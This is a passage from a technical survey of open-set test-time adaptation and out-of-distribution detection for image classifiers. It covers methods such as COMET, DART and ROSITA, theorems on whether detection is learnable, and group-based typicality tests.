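One bad batch therefore hardly changes the pseudo-labels. COMET sorts inputs using two thresholds on the teacher's normalised entropy. An input below 0.25 gets the label of its most probable class, an input above 0.75 counts as unknown, and COMET doesn't learn from those in between. The clear dog from earlier, at 0.18, counts as a dog, and the raccoon, at 0.86, counts as unknown. A picture with probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10% has an entropy of 0.58, so COMET doesn't train on it. The student still has to classify it, using a single threshold of 0.5.

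The student trains with a contrastive loss on the distances between features. This loss pulls pictures with the same known label towards each other, their slightly altered copies and the class prototype, and pushes different classes apart. It also pushes unknown pictures away from all known classes, but doesn't pull them together, since they may belong to several classes. A second, smaller loss term lowers the entropy of known pictures and raises that of unknown ones, as in UniEnt.

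One version of COMET uses source prototypes. The other, which is strictly source-free, averages the features of past inputs with the same pseudo-label. On DomainNet, they reached open-partial H-scores of 49.7% and 49.0%, so the source prototypes added little. OWTTT also reached 49.0%. COMET's advantage over OWTTT was clearer in the partial setting, where its source-free version raised accuracy from 27% to 36%, while OWTTT reached only 28%.

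The teacher changes very little over such tests. After 433 batches of 128, enough to cover every target image in VisDA, the original network still makes up about 65% of the average. In one DomainNet test, varying $\alpha$ from 0.99 to 0.9999 changed the H-score by only 0.2 points. At 0.9999, the teacher is almost a frozen copy of the source model, so COMET's gains there can't depend much on the teacher improving.

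A second network takes up a lot of memory. The Gaussian mixture method of Schlachter and colleagues carries knowledge forward in a compact statistical summary instead. It reduces the features to 64 numbers, $r_i$, and describes each known class by a mean, a covariance and an accumulated weight. With $p_c(x_i)$ as the probability that the model gives class $c$, the updates for batch $k$ are

$$s_k(c) = \alpha\, s_{k-1}(c) + \sum_i p_c(x_i), \qquad \mu_k(c) = \frac{\alpha\, s_{k-1}(c)\,\mu_{k-1}(c) + \sum_i p_c(x_i)\, r_i}{s_k(c)}$$

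and the covariance follows the same pattern. Suppose "dog" has an accumulated weight of 9 and a mean of 10 on some feature. Two pictures arrive with dog probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and feature values of 12 and 2. Ignoring the slight decay from $\alpha$, the weight becomes 10 and the mean 10.1. The system can then delete both pictures' features.

Each new picture gets the label of the class whose Gaussian fits it best, unless the classes fit it so evenly that it counts as unknown. In the main tests, the method set its two entropy thresholds during the first 30 batches so that, on average, a quarter of the pictures counted as known, a quarter counted as unknown and half went unused. The method would therefore still label some pictures "unknown" in a stream that began without any unknown objects.

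On VisDA, the method reached an open-partial H-score of 60.3%, more than 13 points above OWTTT, the next best. On DomainNet, it scored 50.6%, almost the same as the 50.5% for the version of COMET that uses source prototypes. On Office-Home with artworks as the source, it scored 68.8%, slightly below the 69.9% reached with no adaptation.

### How accurate pseudo-labels have to be

These methods learn from pseudo-labels, which are the model's own predictions. Schlachter and colleagues (2025) studied how good pseudo-labels must be. They simulated pseudo-labels on VisDA so that they could set both the share of images used and the share of labels that were correct.

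The simulation first ran the unadapted model and picked the pictures with the most extreme entropies, high or low. The most extreme of these received their true labels, and the rest received wrong ones. For unknown objects, the wrong label was the most probable known class. For known objects, it was the most probable incorrect class, or "unknown" if that class's probability was below the picture's normalised entropy. Most errors on known objects were therefore false "unknown" labels, as with COMET and the Gaussian mixture method.

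The study compared COMET's contrastive and entropy losses, used together, with cross-entropy, the ordinary classification loss. The cross-entropy version used GLC's evenly spread pseudo-labels for unknown objects. The table gives accuracy for the partial setting and H-scores for the other two, all averaged over three runs.

| Setting | No adaptation | Gaussian mixture method | Perfect labels, contrastive | Perfect labels, cross-entropy |
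|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial | 17.1 | 41.2 | 75.6 | 91.9 |
| Open | 31.7 | 59.9 | 75.2 | 76.8 |
| Open-partial | 26.9 | 60.3 | 71.1 | 82.5 |

Even the best streaming method performed well below the same kind of network trained on correct labels in a single pass. The gap was largest in the partial setting, where every rejection is a mistake.

With imperfect labels, the better loss depends on their accuracy. The next table shows open-partial H-scores when the model learns from every picture.

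| Label accuracy | 30% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 36.9 | 48.0 | 53.4 | 58.6 | 65.0 | 68.2 | 71.1 |
| Cross-entropy | 8.9 | 21.5 | 32.0 | 46.4 | 63.7 | 76.5 | 82.5 |

The contrastive loss improved on the unadapted model in all three settings when at least 30% of the labels were correct and it used at least 40% of the pictures. Schlachter and colleagues put the minimum for cross-entropy at 70% correct labels. In the open-partial setting, however, cross-entropy helped with 60% correct labels if it used at least 30% of the pictures. In the open setting, 70% correct labels were enough only if it used at least 70% of the pictures.

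With poor labels, training with cross-entropy led the model to reject almost everything. Removing the false "unknown" labels helped only slightly, so they were not the main reason. Schlachter and colleagues suggest that cross-entropy forces the model toward particular outputs, so contradictory labels leave it uncertain, and it rejects inputs whose entropy is above the threshold. The contrastive loss changes only how close features are to one another, which may make it more tolerant of poor labels.

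They also conclude that the accuracy of labels matters more than their number. With cross-entropy in the open-partial setting, labelling a tenth of the pictures perfectly gave 76.1%, about the same as labelling all of them with 90% accuracy. This supports COMET's practice of skipping doubtful pictures.

When label accuracy was held fixed, using fewer pictures didn't always help. With the contrastive loss and 90% correct labels, using a tenth of the pictures instead of all of them raised accuracy in the partial setting from 33.1% to 57.7%, but lowered the H-score in the open-partial setting from 68.2% to 55.7%. False "unknown" labels probably explain much of the partial result. In one partial test with half the labels correct, ruling out "unknown" labels raised accuracy from 19.0% to 41.4%.

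The simulation held label accuracy constant, but a model that adapts well should produce more accurate labels over time. A contrastive loss also forms compact clusters that suit a Gaussian mixture, and simulated labels can't benefit from that.

### DART: a fixed network and two moving prototypes

DART, the method of Lee and colleagues, adapts only the detector and leaves the network unchanged, so wrong pseudo-labels cannot damage the classifier. For each of several layers, it tracks one prototype for all known inputs and one for all unknown inputs. Lee and colleagues observed that fog or noise moves both groups in the feature space, but the two remain separable along the line between their means.

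On the first batch, DART sorts the pictures by maximum softmax probability and averages the features of the two groups. From then on, it scores a picture by its distances $d_K$ and $d_U$ to the known and unknown prototypes:

$$\text{RDS} = 1 - \frac{d_K}{d_K + d_U}$$

A dog at a distance of 2 from the familiar prototype and 6 from the unfamiliar one scores 0.75, and a raccoon at distances of 5 and 3 scores 0.375, where a higher score means more familiar. DART then splits the batch into two groups again, leaves out extreme cases and moves each prototype towards its group's mean. It averages the scores over the layers to get the final score, because noise mainly makes the groups harder to tell apart in late layers, while defocus mainly does so in early ones.

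If the first split is bad, the two prototypes can end up reversed and stay that way. DART therefore periodically compares them with the images that have a high softmax probability, and swaps them if the "unknown" prototype is clearly closer to those images. Without this check, detection collapsed in a test with one type of noise.

On corrupted ImageNet images, DART had an average AUROC of 0.89 and an FPR95 of 19%, compared with 0.80 and 59% for ODIN, the next best method. DART also ranked first on clean images, with an AUROC of 0.96. On CIFAR-100-C, its AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.84 for a method that stores more features and uses training data.

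DART assumes that the unknown inputs in a given place resemble one another, as unfamiliar vehicles on a road might. Its AUROC fell to 0.68 when five very different unknown datasets were mixed together. The main tests had equal numbers of known and unknown pictures in each batch, but very unbalanced batches can make the prototypes unstable.

### Single images, and a method from November 2026

*Efficient Open Set Single Image Test Time Adaptation of Vision Language Models* (Sreenivas and Biswas, 2024) introduces ROSITA, which handles one image at a time. ROSITA uses CLIP or a similar model to score each image by its similarity to the closest class name. Instead of a batch, it uses a bank of recent scores, which it divides with the same variance rule as OWTTT.

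ROSITA learns only from pictures whose scores are farther from the threshold than their group's average. If the threshold is 0.25, the known group averages 0.30 and the unknown group averages 0.20, a picture scoring 0.27 counts as known, but ROSITA does not learn from it. The features of a picture scoring 0.32 go into a bank of known features, and those of a picture scoring 0.18 go into a bank of unknown features. A contrastive loss then compares each picture selected for learning with its nearest neighbours in both banks. ROSITA updates only the scale and shift of CLIP's normalisation layers.

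ROSITA raised CLIP's AUROC from 0.86 to 0.98 when corrupted ImageNet pictures were the known inputs and house numbers were the unknown ones. The H-score rose only from 41% to 46%, so recognising the corrupted known objects remained difficult.

UAPA, which Hu and colleagues published in November 2026, combines several of these ideas. A fixed copy of the network compares each input with the classifier's weights, as ReNC does at the start. UAPA adds a measure of uncertainty that depends on the overall level of the logits:

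$$U = \frac{C}{\sum_{c=1}^{C}\big(\log(1 + e^{f_c}) + 1\big)}$$

Here $C$ is the number of known classes. Logits of 6, 2 and 2 give an uncertainty of 0.23, while logits of 1, −3 and −3 give 0.68, although their softmax probabilities are identical. UAPA rescales these values within each batch, so the most uncertain image gets a value of about 1 even if it shows a known object. It then lowers or raises entropy as UniEnt does. It also updates a set of target prototypes from stored features, which it clears after every ten batches that contain accepted inputs.

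With corrupted house numbers as the unknowns, adding UAPA to Tent gave an AUROC of 0.96 on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 0.92 for UniEnt. Adaptation has helped far less in detecting the difficult photographs of ImageNet-O. When these were the unknowns among corrupted pictures from Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, UAPA's AUROC was 0.67 with a ResNet-50 and only 0.53 with a vision transformer. DART's AUROC for corrupted ImageNet-O pictures was also just 0.67.

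### What passes from one batch to the next

None of these methods keeps past pictures, but they differ widely in what they do keep. The last column shows what a user would need from the training data besides the finished model.

| Method | Network in use | Also carried forward | Needed from the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | updated normalisation layers | nothing | nothing |
| OWTTT | updated | recent scores, a queue of unknown prototypes, running mean and covariance | class prototypes, overall mean and covariance |
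| UniEnt | updated | a copy of the original network | class prototypes |
| ReNC | updated | one prototype per class | nothing |
| COMET | updated student | the teacher, one prototype per class | class prototypes in one version, nothing in the other |
| Gaussian mixture | updated | mean, covariance and weight per class, two thresholds | nothing |
| DART | unchanged | two prototypes per layer | nothing |
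| ROSITA | updated normalisation layers | recent scores, two banks of features | nothing |
| UAPA | updated | a copy of the original network, one prototype per class, short-lived features | nothing |

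## Can a model that has seen only known classes recognise unknown ones?

Most of the detectors described so far start from a network that learned only the known classes. Researchers disagree about whether such a network can, even in principle, recognise a raccoon as unknown. Learning theorists have proved that no method can recognise unknown classes in every situation, but existing methods do so fairly often on benchmarks.

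### The impossibility theorems

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked when a detector that learns from known data alone can approach the best possible result as those data grow. They combine its two kinds of error into one risk:

$$R_\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

Here $h$ is a classifier that may also answer "unknown", $R_{\text{in}}$ and $R_{\text{out}}$ are its average errors on known and unknown inputs, and $\alpha$ is the share of inputs that are unknown. Detection is learnable if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the lowest risk within its family of classifiers, for every $\alpha$ and every pair of known and unknown distributions under consideration. This is possible only if

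$$\inf_h R_\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

where "inf" stands for the lowest achievable value. On the right, two different classifiers can supply the two minima. On the left, a single classifier has to do both jobs, and the condition requires it to do each as well as a specialist would.

This is because the training data contain no unknown inputs, so the algorithm cannot learn $\alpha$ from them and produces the same classifier whether unknown inputs are rare or common. That classifier must therefore be nearly optimal on known inputs, in case unknown ones are rare, and on unknown inputs, in case they are common.

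Overlap between the two distributions makes this impossible. Suppose 10% of known pictures and 20% of unknown ones are so blurred that nobody could tell which is which. A classifier that accepts everything rejects no known pictures, and one that rejects everything accepts no unknown ones, so both minima on the right can be zero. But any classifier has to either accept or reject the blurred pictures. If half of all inputs are unknown, rejecting them gives an error of 5% and accepting them gives 10%. If one input in ten is unknown, rejecting them gives 9% and accepting them gives 2%. The training data are the same in both cases but the best choice is different, so in one of them the error stays 5 or 7 points above the lowest possible, however many dogs the algorithm has seen. A detector that also learns from the incoming stream has more information, although drift and contamination can look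 alike.

The AUROC doesn't depend on $\alpha$, but Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for it. Suppose half of the known pictures are photographs and half are sketches. A detector that gives sketches higher suspicion scores than photographs has an AUROC of 0.75 if all unknown pictures are sketches and 0.25 if they are all photographs. No one can tell from the known pictures which kind the unknown ones will be.

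Ruling out overlap isn't enough to make detection learnable either. The second theorem concerns families of classifiers with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the family can divide into accepted and rejected ones in every possible way. Neural networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension. This guarantees learnability in ordinary supervised learning, but not in detection if some classifier in the family accepts infinitely many inputs. Fully connected networks can learn detection without overlap only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures formally meet this condition, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible CIFAR pictures. With one known class, the family would also have to include almost every possible way of dividing these pictures into accepted and rejected ones.

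Fang and colleagues find that detection can work in some cases, including far unknowns, which differ clearly from the known pictures in both class and style, but they conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) connects the problem to theory that Natarajan began in 1987 on learning a concept from positive examples alone.

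*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) restates another negative result, which Lily Zhang and colleagues proved in 2021, about detectors that reduce each input to a single score. If many inputs share a score, moving probability among them produces a different distribution with the same scores, so the detector can't distinguish the two. This is less serious than it sounds, because the new distribution could be one with more left-facing dogs and fewer right-facing ones, and no screen should reject those dogs.

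### Allowing as many examples as a problem needs

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, use a less demanding standard, non-uniform learnability. Fang and colleagues require uniform learnability, meaning that the same number of training examples must be enough to reach a given error on every distribution under consideration. Under non-uniform learnability, the algorithm may collect as many examples as it needs for a particular distribution, but it must eventually stop.

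Their learner for far unknowns accepts an input if it is within a given distance $\tau$ of some training example. If every unknown input lies more than $\tau$ from every known one, the learner never accepts an unknown input, and it rejects fewer known ones as examples accumulate. This is essentially the nearest-neighbour detector of Sun and colleagues with $k = 1$.

The number of examples it needs has an upper limit only if the known inputs occupy a region of limited size, and even then the number can be enormous. If they fill a region ten times as wide as $\tau$ in each of ten directions, covering it takes at least 3.9 billion examples.

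A model can learn to recognise near unknowns without such a gap if the density of either the known or the unknown inputs changes gradually, a property called Hölder continuity. That density must then fall towards zero at the border between the two, so few inputs of that kind lie near the border.

Garov and Chaudhuri also consider convex regions, which contain the straight line between any two of their points. The learner can then accept everything inside the smallest convex region that contains its training examples. This fails if nearly all inputs from known classes lie on the rim of a disc. With finitely many examples, the region is a polygon that touches the rim only at its corners, so almost every new input from a known class falls outside it. The problem disappears if the known inputs have a density, because they then cannot concentrate on the rim.

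| Assumption about known and unknown inputs | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | no | no |
| A gap wider than τ | yes | if the known region has a limited size |
| No overlap, gradual density | yes | if the known region has a limited size |
| No overlap, convex known region | no, in two or more dimensions | no, in two or more dimensions |
| No overlap, convex known region with a density | yes | no, in two or more dimensions |

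The result in the first row disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension would be enough if the family contained a perfect classifier. The counterexample uses classifiers that each accept every number from 0 to 1 except one. A finite sample of accepted numbers can't reveal which one is missing. Without further assumptions, no learner can guarantee an expected error below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$. If one input in ten is unknown, this bound is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error of accepting everything.

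Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data have helpful properties like those in the table, but their theorems don't establish that real data have them. Even if pictures of raccoons and dogs differ clearly, a detector that uses a network's features works only if those features preserve the difference.

### Far features and uncertain labels

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, by Yucen Lily Li and colleagues, makes this objection. A feature-based detector measures whether an input's features lie far from those of the training data. A logit-based detector measures whether the model is unsure which known class to choose. Neither quantity is the probability that the input comes from elsewhere, which by Bayes' rule is

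$$P(\text{unknown} \mid x) = \frac{\alpha\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}{\alpha\, p_{\text{out}}(x) + (1-\alpha)\, p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

Known data can supply only $p_{\text{in}}$, the density of known inputs, but the probability that an input is unknown also depends on $p_{\text{out}}$, the density of unknown inputs. If known and unknown inputs are equally common ($\alpha = 0.5$) and $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ is 0.01, that probability is 9% when $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ is 0.001 and 91% when it is 0.1.

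To show how features can fail, Li and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The network classified the known objects with 95% accuracy, but using the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs gave an AUROC of only 0.537. The features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, because training had not required the network to distinguish cats from other furry animals.

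A classifier can also be unsure about known inputs and confident about unknown ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, which makes a classifier unsure of the label even though the photographs are known inputs. Li and colleagues found that logit-based scores separated these from photographs of unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. ImageNet models were as confident about pictures of striped textures as about known objects, and all the logit-based scores did about as badly as guessing on them. Across 14 ImageNet models, these scores missed more than 60% of unknown inputs on average at the usual threshold.

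Their language example is less convincing. They trained the model BART to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and its scores failed to flag more than 95% of sentence pairs from a second dataset, SNLI, as unfamiliar. But SNLI uses the same task and the same three labels, so a useful screen should probably accept those pairs.

One proposed remedy is to measure the model's uncertainty about its own parameters, for example by comparing several separately trained networks. Li and colleagues argue that this uncertainty shrinks as known data accumulate. A model trained on unlimited pictures of dogs, frogs and birds would be certain of its parameters even when shown a raccoon. In an experiment with three known classes, detection got worse as the training set grew.

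Adding an "unknown" class helped only when its training examples resembled the later unknowns. Li and colleagues trained a network with keyboards and porcupines as known classes and cups and skyscrapers as "unknown". It recognised bottles and cans as unknown but had trouble with hamsters and mice.

### Differences that a detector can't single out

A detector may fail because the network's features don't distinguish known from unknown inputs, or because it can't use the difference that the features contain. Li and colleagues separated these two problems with an oracle, a linear classifier trained on features of both known and unknown pictures. They tested two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with unfamiliar objects, textures, and plants and animals as the unknowns. On the hardest set, even the oracle couldn't cleanly separate known from unknown pictures. They treat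 the oracle's error as irreducible, though a nonlinear classifier might do somewhat better with the same features.

When the Mahalanobis detector used only the directions in feature space that best revealed a given set of unknowns, its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the transformers, this nearly closed the gap to the oracle. But directions chosen for one set of unknowns made detection worse on the others, so nobody could have chosen the right directions in advance.

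The relative Mahalanobis distance was meant to counter the same problem, which can be serious. Suppose a network has 2,048 independent features, each with a variance of 1, and unknown inputs differ from known ones by 3 units along a single direction. A detector that uses only that direction has an AUROC of 0.98. The squared Mahalanobis distance adds up all 2,048 directions. For known inputs it averages 2,048 with a standard deviation of 64, and the shift adds only 9 to that average, so the AUROC falls to 0.54.

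Balachandran found a similar gap in images, text and scanned documents. In 19 tests whose unknown classes were absent from training, a linear classifier trained on examples labelled as known or unknown had an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00. Detectors trained without those labels almost always did worse. Balachandran calls such differences "decodable but not detectable".

The gap was often modest, at 0.001 for house numbers against CIFAR-10 and between 0.02 and 0.10 for most near unknowns. The hardest case was an internet discussion group about Mac hardware, where the labelled classifier reached 0.88 and the best detector 0.60. These gaps are approximate because the labelled classifier and some of the detectors worked on different representations of the input. Balachandran reported in an earlier version of the paper that the gap grows as unknowns come closer to the known classes, but withdrew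 this claim because the measure of closeness was itself a detection score. With an independent measure, the correlation weakened from −0.79 to −0.035.

According to the same analysis, not every failure is evidence for the impossibility view. A third detector switches off parts of the network and records how the network's response changes. It scored 0.326, far below chance, in the flawed memo test described earlier, and 0.911 after the correction.

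Balachandran used this episode to design a check for other benchmarks. It flags a suspected trained class when a classifier trained with labels separates it almost perfectly but the best detector without labels stays below 0.65. In tests on only four networks, the check caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean tests. Across 24 standard combinations of network and unknown dataset, it flagged only one, a CIFAR-100 network tested on CIFAR-10. Balachandran attributes that flag to the difficulty of the pair, so this kind of leak doesn't explain poor results on the standard image tests.

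### Networks trained on one kind of image

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet contain many kinds of photograph, but a hospital's classifier may have been trained only on tissue slides. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) argue that training does not lead such a network to represent the features common to all slides, because they don't help distinguish its classes. They prove this for an idealised form of training that keeps only the information needed to predict the labels. In their tests, models trained on medical images had an FPR95 of 53% for handwritten digits, even though the digits look nothing like medical images.

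Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, extended the tests to eight collections, including satellite images, food, rocks and yoga poses. They measured how many directions the features effectively use:

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \hat\lambda_i \log \hat\lambda_i\Big)$$

where $\hat\lambda_i$ is the share of the variance along direction $i$. If five directions share the variance equally, the result is 5. In six of the eight collections it was close to the number of known classes, although the network had 2,048 features. For colon tissue, with six known classes, it was 5.2.

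The loss of information was only partial, whereas it would be complete under the idealised theorem. In most tests, foreign images had slightly more of their features outside the main directions than known images did, but the difference was often too small for the usual scores to detect.

Their remedy, teacher-guided training, takes the missing information from DINOv2, a model pretrained on a broad range of images. For each training picture, it removes from the teacher's features the directions that separate the known classes. The rest, $u$, describes such things as style and the type of camera or scanner. A small extra network $g$ must predict $u$ from the student's features $z$:

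$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\big[1 - \cos(g(z), u)\big]$$

The first term is the usual classification loss, and $\lambda$ was 1. After training, the engineers discard the teacher and the extra network, so the classifier runs at its normal speed.

The table gives the average FPR95 over the eight collections, here the share of known inputs wrongly rejected, as in *OpenOOD v1.5*.

| Network and score | Images from other domains | Held-out classes of the same domain |
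|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, energy | 52.7% | 73.9% |
| ResNet-50 with teacher, energy | 41.7% | 67.5% |
| ResNet-50, Mahalanobis | 25.6% | 70.1% |
| ResNet-50 with teacher, Mahalanobis | 13.9% | 59.1% |
| DINOv2 alone, Mahalanobis | 1.1% | 81.2% |

DINOv2 almost never confuses a satellite image with a tissue slide, but it is worse than the trained classifier at noticing an unfamiliar type of tissue. The 2025 paper therefore proposed using both. A nearest-neighbour check on DINOv2's features first rejects images from other domains, and an ordinary detector on the classifier's features then examines the rest. Teacher-guided training improved detection of both other domains and held-out classes, but the error for held-out classes remained high, a problem that Yang and colleagues call "largely unsolved".

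Both remedies also concede part of the argument. They work by bringing in a model that has seen far more than the known classes.

Training without labels doesn't avoid the problem. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, prove a matching result for networks that learn from a substitute task, such as recognising that two altered images come from the same picture. If the network can solve that task without information about the labels, idealised training discards that information. For example, a network trained this way on faces made little use of the eyebrows and mouth, which it would need to detect an unfamiliar expression. Ordinary benchmarks can miss this failure because they take their unknowns from other datasets. Yang, Yu and Desell instead split the classes of one dataset at random into known and unknown ones.

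### Detectors that work anyway

The main reply to these arguments is that detectors often succeed. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) tested methods from both fields on both fields' benchmarks. With small networks trained from scratch, the maximum logit had an average AUROC of 0.944 with CIFAR-10 as the known data and six other datasets as the unknown data. It averaged 0.903 on four open-set tests.

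They also found that methods' results on the two kinds of test were strongly correlated. This matters because the open-set tests include splits of a single dataset, where methods have no change of style to exploit. The correlation shows that methods tend to rank similarly on both kinds of test, but it is little evidence of how well any of them detects a particular near unknown.

Wang and colleagues offer an explanation for the successes. Known pictures tended to produce longer feature vectors than unknown ones, and the maximum logit and energy both reflect this. A network that has learned nothing about raccoons may therefore respond weakly to a picture of one, because the picture contains few of the features it learned for dogs, frogs and birds. But this can't help when an unknown object has the same learned features as a known one, as the dogs did for the network that knew cats.

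Results were weaker at a larger scale. When the ImageNet classes were known and other classes from a larger version of ImageNet were unknown, the maximum logit scored 0.80 on the easier set and 0.75 on the harder one. Outlier exposure, which had been almost perfect on the small OOD tests, did worse than ordinary training on average. Training methods that produced more accurate classifiers also gave better detection on small datasets, but worse detection on large ones.

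The theorems and the benchmarks are compatible, since the theorems concern guarantees over whole families of distributions and the benchmarks sample a few. It is unclear how often real unknowns resemble the cases where detection fails. Results on CIFAR-10 are mixed. Li and colleagues' network, trained on three classes, scored 0.537 on dogs. Networks of the same basic design in Wang and colleagues' test, trained on six classes, averaged 0.925 on the other four. The difference could come from the number of known classes, the choice of score, or the choice of dogs to illustrate a failure.

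A systematic test could distinguish between these explanations. Three known classes can be chosen from ten in 120 ways, and testing each network on each of the seven remaining classes would give 840 results for every score. Repeating the test with six known classes would show how much variety in training helps. Each result should be compared with that of a classifier trained with labels, like Li and colleagues' oracle. If that classifier also failed, the features probably lacked the information, and a new score would be unlikely to help. If it succeeded where the detectors failed, the problem would be choosing the right directions.

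The networks would also have to start from random weights. Yang and colleagues' ResNet-50 and the image networks in Balachandran's leak tests were pretrained on ImageNet, so they had seen more than their known classes. Repeating the experiment on tissue slides or satellite images, with the held-out classes drawn at random, would show whether the answer holds beyond everyday photographs.

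## How much depends on seeing many inputs at once?

Lin and colleagues, who developed ReNC, say that OOD detection and universal domain adaptation both need entire batches of data at once. If they are right, neither approach suits a camera or a clinic where each input needs an answer as it arrives.

For OOD detection, the claim is mostly wrong. It directly follows a list of post-hoc scores based on logits, features and gradients, nearly all of which are computed from one picture at a time. Even a nearest-neighbour detector compares that picture only with stored training pictures. Benchmarks need many inputs because the AUROC compares the scores of known and unknown inputs, but a deployed detector doesn't have to calculate it.

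The claim does fit methods that look for structure among the new inputs. GLC clusters the whole target set, and DANCE compares each target picture with all the others. The claim also fits one CLIP-based detector, *OT-DETECTOR* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which matches a whole group of pictures to the class names in a single calculation.

The table compares the main families by the five kinds of data access. It leaves out the data that trained the original classifier.

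| Family | Training data to build the detector | Training record kept in use | Outside data | Whole target set | Batch of incoming inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, energy, ODIN, ReAct | for the threshold and settings | no | no | no | no |
| Mahalanobis, nearest neighbour, ViM | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Outlier exposure | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| WOODS, SAL | yes | no | no | a collected sample | no |
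| MCM, NegLabel | for the threshold | no | a web-trained model | no | no |
| OT-DETECTOR | for the threshold | no | a web-trained model | works best with it | yes |
| UAN, DANCE, OVANet | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| GLC, LEAD | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Tent, OWTTT, UniEnt, ReNC, COMET | some methods | some methods | no | no | yes |
| DART | no | no | no | no | yes, at least to start |
| ROSITA | no | no | a web-trained model | no | no, but a memory of past inputs |

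"Entire batches" could refer to either of the last two columns. Universal adaptation needs the whole target set, but usually only during training. ReNC needs a batch rather than the whole set, because it fits its rejection threshold to the scores of each incoming batch. Its variance rule can't split a batch of one, and it always splits a batch of two if their scores differ, even if both pictures show dogs.

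A few post-hoc detectors also need a batch. RTL, for example, fits a regression between detection scores and features within each batch. In Lee and colleagues' tests of DART, RTL with batches of 200 had a higher AUROC on clean pictures than the softmax baseline for CIFAR-100 (0.81 versus 0.75), but a lower one for ImageNet (0.84 versus 0.87).

### Why a group reveals more than one input

Averaging scores over many inputs reduces noise. Suppose the scores of known inputs follow a standard normal distribution, and those of unknown inputs follow the same distribution shifted up by 1. The AUROC is then 0.76, the same as the softmax baseline's for near unknowns on ImageNet. If inputs are screened one at a time, a threshold of 1.645 wrongly rejects 5% of known inputs and catches only 26% of unknown ones.

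The average of $n$ independent scores has a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the threshold for the average can be much lower. If a share $q$ of the group is unknown, a test with 5% false alarms fires with probability

$$P(\text{alarm}) = \Phi\big(q\sqrt{n} - 1.645\big)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. For ten unknown inputs, this gives 94%. For one unknown input among nine known ones, it gives 9%, hardly more than the 5% for a group with no unknown inputs at all.

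| Inputs in the group | All unknown | One in ten unknown | All known, but every score 0.3 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | – | 9% |
| 10 | 94% | 9% | 24% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 26% | 91% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 94% | almost 100% |

A group test can detect that a group contains unknown inputs, but it doesn't show which ones they are. When one input in ten is unknown, it takes a group of 1,000 to match the 94% detection rate for a group of ten unknown inputs. Rejecting all 1,000 would discard 900 known inputs along with the 100 unknown ones. Using the highest score in the group instead of the average hardly helps. With one unknown input among ten and the same 5% false-alarm rate, that test raises an alarm 10% of the time.

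The last column shows what happens if light fog raises the score of every known input by 0.3. The false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 9% for single inputs and to 91% for groups of 100, because averaging makes any consistent change easier to detect, including one that a useful screen should ignore. The average score of a large group is good evidence that something has changed, but it isn't enough to distinguish domain shift from category shift.

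### The typicality test

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, built a group test for generative models that give unfamiliar pictures too high a likelihood. They start from the fact that the most probable point of a distribution can be very unlike a typical sample. In a high-dimensional Gaussian, for example, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie far from it.

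Their test therefore asks whether a group's average log-likelihood is close to the usual value, rather than whether it is high. For a group of $M$ pictures, it computes

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \left|\, \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) \;-\; \hat{H} \,\right|$$

where $\hat{H}$ is the average of $-\log p(x)$ over the training pictures. To set the threshold, they draw many groups of $M$ pictures from held-out known data, compute $\hat{\epsilon}$ for each group and take the value that 99% of them stay below. Each group size needs its own threshold, but a developer can calculate all of them in advance. In use, the test needs only the generative model, $\hat{H}$ and the threshold.

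The table shows the share of unknown groups that the test rejected when the model was a normalizing flow. The test wrongly rejected about 1% to 2% of known groups.

| Known data | Unknown data | Groups of 2 | Groups of 10 | Groups of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| clothing | handwritten digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
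| clothing | letters | 8% | 69% | 100% |

Ten pictures were enough to detect the house numbers that the flow's likelihood had missed. However, every group came from a single dataset, which is when averaging helps most. The results don't show how the test would perform on a group of one house number and nine CIFAR-10 pictures.

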